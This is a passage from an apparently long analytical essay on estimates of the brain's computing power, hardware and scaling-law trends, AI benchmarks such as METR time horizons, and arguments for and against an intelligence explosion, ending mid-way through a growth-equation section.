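| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods compared | 10^15 probably enough | 10^13 to 10^17 from mechanisms; small chance of more than 10^21 | None |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Connections × a lower firing rate | 10^14 | Possibly as low as 10^13 | Human-level AI by 2029 |

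### What a computer would have to copy

Firing rates explain part of the spread in the estimates, and most of the rest comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's detail matters. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 for each neuron. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without following each one. Copying the brain neuron by neuron could take a thousand times more computing power, and following the chemistry inside each neuron would take even more.

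Bostrom cautioned that engineers may not learn how to write such efficient programs until they have built and studied a whole artificial brain. In that case, 10^14 operations per second would be enough only after somebody had already built a human-level machine with more computing power.

Counting operations also leaves out memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 10^14 bytes. Kurzweil estimated that storing everything a person knows would take 10^13 bits, a little over 10^12 bytes, but that recording the state of every connection would take 10^18 bits. Moravec didn't expect memory to be a separate obstacle, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction they performed per second. AI chips don't follow this pattern. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, or one byte for every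 12,000 operations per second. By Moravec's estimate, it would take 1,250 of these chips to hold the contents of one brain.

Moving data can be harder than doing arithmetic on it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by communication, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a machine follows links in a large network. The research group put the brain at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, up to ten times the level of the best supercomputers in 2015. Those supercomputers had passed 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, so a machine could exceed Kurzweil's estimate for the brain and still be behind the brain in communication. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 10^14 TEPS in 2020.

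Neuroscientists also don't know how the brain encodes information. A simple model is enough if only a neuron's average firing rate carries information, but if the exact timing of each pulse matters, the computer has to track it. Bostrom thought that tracking signals to the nearest millisecond would multiply his estimate by ten. Kurzweil was also guessing about the brain's code when he allowed 10^3 calculations per signal.

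### When the hardware arrived

Dates in different columns of the table below are not directly comparable, because they rest on different measures of speed. The standard ranking of supercomputers measures their speed on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. AI chips mostly multiply 16-bit numbers, which carry about three, and manufacturers quote a theoretical peak speed that real programs rarely reach. The table leaves out Cerebras processors, each of which fills an entire silicon wafer.

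| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Supercomputer (64-bit, measured) | Single AI chip (16-bit, peak) | Graphics card for about $1,000 (peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | 2002, Earth Simulator | 2016, Nvidia P100 | 2017, GTX 1080 Ti (32-bit) |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | 2005, Blue Gene/L | 2017, Nvidia V100 | 2018, RTX 2080 Ti (16-bit) |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, 2020 | 2008, Roadrunner | 2022, Nvidia H100 (1% short) | Not by 2025 |
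| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2011, K computer | Not by 2025 | Not by 2025 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper end | 2018, Summit | Not by 2025 | Not by 2025 |

The date when computers reach an estimate can shift by years depending on the number format used to measure their speed. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 6 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers, 2 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10^14 on 4-bit numbers. So by then $1,000 could buy Moravec's 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. Nvidia's largest chip of 2025 passed 10^16 operations a second, but only with 4-bit numbers, which can take 16 different values. Nobody knows whether that is precise enough to imitate a synapse.

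The hardware forecasts were mostly accurate. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it with 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030, and Sony's $500 PlayStation 5 did so in 2020 with 32-bit numbers. Supercomputers passed both ends of Bostrom's range within the periods he gave. Kurzweil was right that supercomputers would reach 10^16 early in the 2010s but wrong about the price. In 2025, $1,000 still bought less than a fortieth of that speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

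Cheap hardware was far slower than the record-setting supercomputers. A supercomputer first reached 10^15 operations per second in 2008. Personal computers that year only roughly matched a brain weighing a tenth of a gram, according to a passage from Moravec that the Foresight Institute reprinted.

None of the supercomputers that passed these estimates produced human-level AI. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 in 2005 and was used much of the time to simulate nuclear weapons. Bostrom noted that October that the estimate had been passed, and added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. The K computer and Summit passed the higher estimates but came no closer to human-level AI. Whether any machine has reached human level in 2026 is disputed, but the systems with a serious claim to it appeared many years after supercomputers passed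 these estimates.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a supercomputer with enough power to match the brain would exist by around 2010 if the trend in hardware continued. He did not expect anyone to use such an expensive machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available more cheaply. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000, and in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1995) expected robots to surpass people in about fifty years. Critics sometimes treat 2010 as his failed date for AI itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, for example, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec projects strong AI for around that year. The criticism is fair against anyone who treats a date for hardware as a date for intelligence, which Moravec did not do.

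### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity on much more computing power than that of a single brain. He multiplied 10^16 calculations per second per brain by about 10^10 people to get 10^26 for all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new computers would provide 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined.

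Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and that a year's new hardware would provide 10^35, a billion times the power of all human brains combined. He did not choose an earlier date because he thought the computing power available before the 2040s would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that nothing explains why the decisive change should come at a billion times human capacity. If machines matched the whole human race in the early 2030s, that would presumably already be a profound disruption. The calculation also compares all existing brains with only the computers made in one year, when it should count all existing computers. This matters less, since computers last only a few years.

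Kurzweil argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly affect the date. In 2005 he calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing power than he thought, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and a factor of a billion would add about 21 years. These delays are short only if price-performance doubles faster and faster. If it instead doubles every 2.1 years, as it recently has for AI chips, a factor of a thousand adds 21 years and a factor of a billion adds 63. At that rate, with the RTX 5080's 16-bit speed in 2025 as the starting point, $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations a second in about 2106.

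Kurzweil kept 2045 as the date of the singularity when he lowered his estimate of the brain's processing power in 2024, but the lower estimate makes that date harder to justify. At 10^14 calculations per second per brain, all human brains together perform about 10^24, a hundredth of the earlier total. That should bring the singularity forward by about five years at the pace he assumed in 2005, but at the recent pace of improvement in AI chips it would still not arrive until the 2090s.

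### Hardware as a condition

The crossings show that brain-level processing power is not enough for human-level intelligence. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to take about a decade longer. In an earlier talk, which Edge published as *The Singularity*, he called the software the more controversial part.

The best defence of the link between hardware and intelligence is that the fastest supercomputers don't matter if AI researchers can't use them. Moravec noted that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second because research budgets shrank as prices fell. From 1990 the power available to AI researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. Bostrom allowed up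 to ten years between the first supercomputer with enough power and similar access for AI researchers. His lower estimate of the brain's processing power put that access at 2014 to 2018, and a single chip passed 10^14 operations per second in 2017, shortly before large language models took off. But he expected the software to come from neuroscientists working out how the brain learns, and language models were not developed that way.

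The economist Robin Hanson suspected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech recognition because these fields needed so much computing power, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to need more knowledge. Hanson saw no reason to expect faster computers to solve those problems at the same pace. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both knowledge and computing power. He conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 10^14 operations a second, something other than computing power would hold them back.

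Some amount of hardware is necessary. In Moravec's experience, a robot could follow a white line with a million instructions per second but needed about 100 million to follow a road. In the 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, insisted that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. But those computers were too slow even for basic stereo vision in real time.

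These estimates don't show that a machine needs as much processing power as a brain. A language model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and it performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment it produces. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and produces 50 fragments a second therefore needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, which is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Models of that size can write working programs and hold long conversations, though they don't control a body or go on learning as a brain does. Training such a model takes vastly more computing than running it. Estimates of the brain's speed don't measure the computing needed for training, because they leave out both the years a person spends learning and the evolution that shaped the brain.

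## From processing power to machine intelligence

In a 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the singularity, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Over the next ten years, supercomputers passed one estimate of the brain's processing power after another without becoming intelligent, which supported his view. In the same years, though, AI researchers found a fairly dependable way to turn computing power into ability, and they have since measured how much computing power each improvement takes.

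### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a fuller case against Kurzweil's date of 2045 in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that nobody could write the software for a superhuman mind without first understanding human cognition in depth. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

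Allen and Greaves considered other ways to get the software, as AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* explains. Engineers might copy a brain from scans, but they would still need to know how its parts behave. They might also build something equivalent from scratch, but Allen called AI "narrow, rigid, and brittle", according to the website Big Think. He expected the complexity brake to slow that work too. AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves's essay doesn't measure progress in either field. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, that doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date.

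In a reply that the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints at length, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that design at tens of millions of bytes, far too few to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. But a short design can still be hard to understand. Biologists still can't fully simulate the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though its wiring was published in 1986.

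Kurzweil also observed that much of AI had advanced with little insight into how the brain does similar things, and this turned out to be the better argument. Cannon (2011) similarly argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model a system they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scanning. Nobody has yet scanned a human brain and run the copy, but machine learning avoided the need for understanding in a different way.

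### Learning without an explanation

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable parameters. A training program feeds it an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up using, and researchers often can't say what they are.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards. AlexNet got 15.3% of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, and much of the improvement since then came from faster chips and a far larger collection of labelled photographs. Eight years later, OpenAI used several hundred thousand times as much computation to train its language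 model GPT-3.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to treat computing power as fixed because it changes little during a project, so they add their own knowledge instead. Cheaper computing later allows general methods to overtake their work. In Sutton's chess example, many researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when massive search on special hardware defeated Kasparov.

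Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that deep understanding has to come first, at least for the many tasks that language models can do. Their "complexity brake" could still exist in another form, with each improvement requiring more resources than the last.

### The price of a lower error

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, L, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that the loss falls as a power of training compute C, roughly L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

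Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never completely predictable. Chinchilla, a model trained to test the method, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion fragments, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the minimum.

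Halving that gap means halving both fractions. The number of parameters has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, and the data by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it rises about 91-fold. The loss then falls from 1.94 to 1.81, so the probability the model typically gives to the right fragment rises from 14% to 16%. At the floor it would be 18%. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got slightly different constants, which imply that the same improvement takes about 50 times the compute.

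These returns diminish steeply. Developers have kept progress going by raising training compute four- or fivefold a year. At that pace, a 91-fold increase takes about three years. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, with price-performance doubling every 2.1 years, the same increase would take nearly 14 years.

The regularity also lets developers estimate a model's loss before they pay to train it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But the formula depends on data as well as compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text comes to about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training datasets kept growing at the same pace. Developers have since relied more on model-generated text and on practice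 problems with checkable answers, which the original scaling laws don't cover.

### Moving the threshold to training

Training Chinchilla took far more computing than the brain estimates cover. A processor working at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, could in theory run the model at about 7,000 fragments of text a second, but would need almost 19 years to train it.

The computer scientist Eric Baum had already drawn attention to evolution as training on the largest scale. It packed a huge amount of information into the structure of the brain, and Baum thought AI would somehow have to repeat that process. The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) treats this as a reason for pessimism. Its author did not expect to live to see a machine pass a strong version of the Turing test, which requires a machine to be taken for a human in conversation.

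Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a forecast in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI system whose effects would rival the Industrial Revolution. Her low estimate, about 10^24 FLOP, was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds (30 years). Her high estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, was all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since neurons first evolved. For most of her other estimates, which lay in between, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used scaling laws to work out how much training it would need.

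Cotra gave 5% weight to the childhood figure, 10% to the evolutionary one and 65% to the estimates from neural networks. She gave 10% to an estimate based on the size of the genome and the last 10% to the chance that training would take more compute than any of these figures. After adding forecasts of prices, budgets and better algorithms, she estimated a 50% chance of such a system by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to 2040.

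The extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, so the result depends mainly on the weights, which don't come from any experiment. Developers passed the childhood figure of 10^24 FLOP in 2022. The resulting models were impressive, but none had effects on that scale, so the figure failed as a threshold, much as the brain estimates had. In the essay that contains his imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Yudkowsky attacked this whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that one sets no useful limit for the other. Cotra's defence is that a wide range of possible requirements is more honest than a single guess, and she did at least count the right kind of compute for systems that learn.

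Even that distinction has since become less clear, because developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. A model that fails a test after training may therefore pass if its user runs it with enough computing power.

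### Better algorithms

Any compute threshold based on 2020 methods falls as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months cuts the requirement by a factor of about 380, and halving every five months by a factor of about 17 million.

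A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), shows one reason the estimates vary so much. Some algorithms are much better only on big machines, so the gains from better algorithms and bigger machines are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues' method implies for 2012 to 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, those they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute.

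Progress can also speed up without faster growth in compute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's own index of benchmarks, or standard tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from the published report.

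### Sudden and gradual gains

A language model's abilities can improve abruptly even when its loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23 FLOP.

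Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p passes with probability p^10. It passes 3% of the time when p is 70%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%. Steady improvement on each symbol therefore looks like a sudden leap on the test. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. With partial credit, the models' arithmetic improved smoothly.

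All-or-nothing scoring explained many of the sudden jumps in model performance, but people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong symbol may not run at all, so gradual progress can still make a model useful quite suddenly. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring.

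A single model can also surprise forecasters. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's newest flagship model can do without writing out its reasoning. The model can probably do tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although it solved so many of the problems that the estimate is rough. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

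None of this supports a single threshold of computing power above which machines become intelligent. Two families of models became able to do arithmetic at different levels of compute, and other abilities appeared at other levels.

### What the benchmarks measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch, the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since risen by roughly 14 or 15 points a year, without a sudden jump. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of practical ability, so 15 points a year may be a large or a small practical gain. The index also inherits its benchmarks'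 bias towards questions with definite answers.

Scores have risen more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Part of this steepness comes from the scoring, which squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human reference gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Results also depend on the software around the model. On the day it scored 62.7%, Astra also scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage its memory of the game. The foundation does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

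METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how an AI model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the AI works. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, which implies that it doubled at least every four and a half months.

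The measurement has held up to some checks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new horizons generally lay within the old margins of error. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the set contained too few long tasks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the gains just after GPT-4 look more impressive than they were, but it doesn't account for the later growth from one hour to 16.

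The recent pace may also be partly due to a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Developers have greatly expanded this method, which could grow much faster than total training compute because it used only a small share at first. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share. No slowdown is clear yet. In November METR added much longer tasks, and performance on work that a program can check was still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

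### Judgement and reliability

Allen's description of AI as narrow is out of date, since one model can now write software, solve unfamiliar puzzles and discuss medicine. The prediction about the Turing test also looks weak. Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, and the participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A strong version of the test would last longer and use expert judges. Pinker's remark is still correct as he worded it, because computing power produces ability only when combined with suitable data and algorithms.

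Allen's other complaint, that AI is brittle, still has merit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly. METR's main tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Their length is measured by how long they take people who are new to the project.

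Judgement is harder to train because no program can reliably reward it. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included more open-ended tasks. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, but choosing a promising research question is much more like them than like fixing a bug.

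AI systems are also unreliable on tasks as long as their 50% horizon, which they fail half the time. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent's failures resemble radioactive decay, with a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of the task. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew longer by one 50% horizon. Under this model, an AI system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR's measured 80% horizons have often been shorter than the model implies. METR can't measure 99% horizons accurately, because it would need many more very short tasks.

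Those who expect rapid progress answer that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon, so reliability may simply arrive later. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, or two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, doubts that this holds outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His data cover only four months at two companies, and Anthropic has not released comparable figures. But the data come from the messy work that METR's main tasks leave out, and a machine has to do that work dependably before it can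 replace a researcher.

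## AI that improves AI

A machine that can do research could work on AI itself. Such recursive self-improvement already happens on a small scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that found better algorithms and cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. A gain like that may be a one-off saving. For an intelligence explosion, each gain has to help produce the next, and later gains have to come faster or grow larger.

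### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines, because it would be better at every intellectual activity. It doesn't follow that the machine could design something better than itself.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. This shows at most that each machine is better than the last, not how much better it is or how long it takes to build.

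Chalmers set out the full argument in three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine about as intelligent as people.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

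In Prinz's (2013) summary, the first premise assumes that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. The second assumes that they will create AI by an "extendible method", which Chalmers defines as one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). Machine learning fits this definition well because developers can add data and computing power, but a method that only copied existing brains might not fit it.

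The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers bases it on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer's skill at building intelligent systems always rises at least in proportion to its own intelligence. The thesis implies that a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 generations of 10% gains, the machines would be a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, if intelligence can be measured that way. That would take about six years at one month per generation, and 365 years at five years per generation.

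Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article published by IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The written version is clearer, describing AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, though it gives no unit for measuring the distance. Chalmers's timescale is much longer than Kurzweil's. In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators* (2012), he describes his claim as superintelligence "within centuries", again unless something prevents it.

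### Gains that may not last

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the assumption that the gains will continue in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human level, but asks what reason there is to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is many times greater than ours.

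Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis briefly, with the example of Alan Turing. He says Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that the thesis is a general claim, but this evidence comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that gains were proportionate then and still deny that they will be after many rounds of self-improvement.

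Suppose the first generation gains 10%, and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so the next two are 9% and 8.1%. The first few generations look much like steady 10% growth, and every machine is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires. But the total improvement never exceeds about 2.7 times, whereas steady 10% gains would compound without limit.

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design a computer. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it weakens the general argument less, because researchers can now test AI systems directly on AI research.

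World population shows how accelerating growth can end. It grew rapidly for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to it that reached infinity in 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people, and United Nations projections cited by Thorstad show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Several of Thorstad's other doubts are about what might slow the process. Ideas for improvement get harder to find, hardware runs into physical limits, and some parts of the work may be hard to speed up. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.

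He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that the computing power applied to chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. But the chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. They use Elo ratings, and as Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in the more basic measure. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so "exponential growth in intelligence" is hard to confirm or refute.

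Thorstad makes similar criticisms of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied, divided by the difficulty of making further improvements. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supports this by claiming that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. But chipmakers had to increase their research enormously to keep up that pace, which suggests that improvement was becoming harder.

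### Replies to Thorstad

Readers debated Thorstad's paper at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Under Harris's summary of the paper, one commenter argued that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves, since human scientific ability is a by-product of simpler skills such as using tools. If so, much greater intelligence than ours is possible. This is a reasonable argument about how far machines could surpass us, but it doesn't show how quickly they would do so.

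Other commenters thought Thorstad made too much of bottlenecks. AI developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. When better algorithms are hard to find, they can build larger models. Such substitutions have often worked, so a shortage of one input doesn't prove there is a bottleneck. The argument depends on how easily one input can replace another, which researchers can try to measure.

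Commenters on another forum post, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, disagreed about how long the acceleration has to last. One thought a few days could be enough, because history changes course as soon as people are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. The reply was that acceleration which soon fades produces something like the population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. They were partly arguing about the meaning of "singularity". A short burst that ended just above human level would be historic, but it would not produce the enormous intelligence that Chalmers and Bostrom describe.

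According to *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but recursive self-improvement could plausibly change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

The most important reply is that an explosion can happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad's defenders point out that his paper treats diminishing returns as a reason to ask for a strong argument for an explosion, not as a decisive objection. People usually make that argument with a growth equation.

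### The growth equation

Economists often describe this kind of feedback as dA/dt = kA^r. Here A is the ability of AI systems, t is time, k is a constant that sets the starting pace, and r measures how strongly current ability affects further progress. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. The percentage growth rate is kA^(r−1), so it falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1.

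If A starts at 1 and r is not 1, the solution is A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)). When r is above 1, the expression in square brackets falls to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. With k = 0.5 and r = 1.5, this happens at t = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. When r is 1, the solution is A = e^(kt), which is finite at every date. The table compares three values of r, all with k = 0.5 and time in years.

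| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

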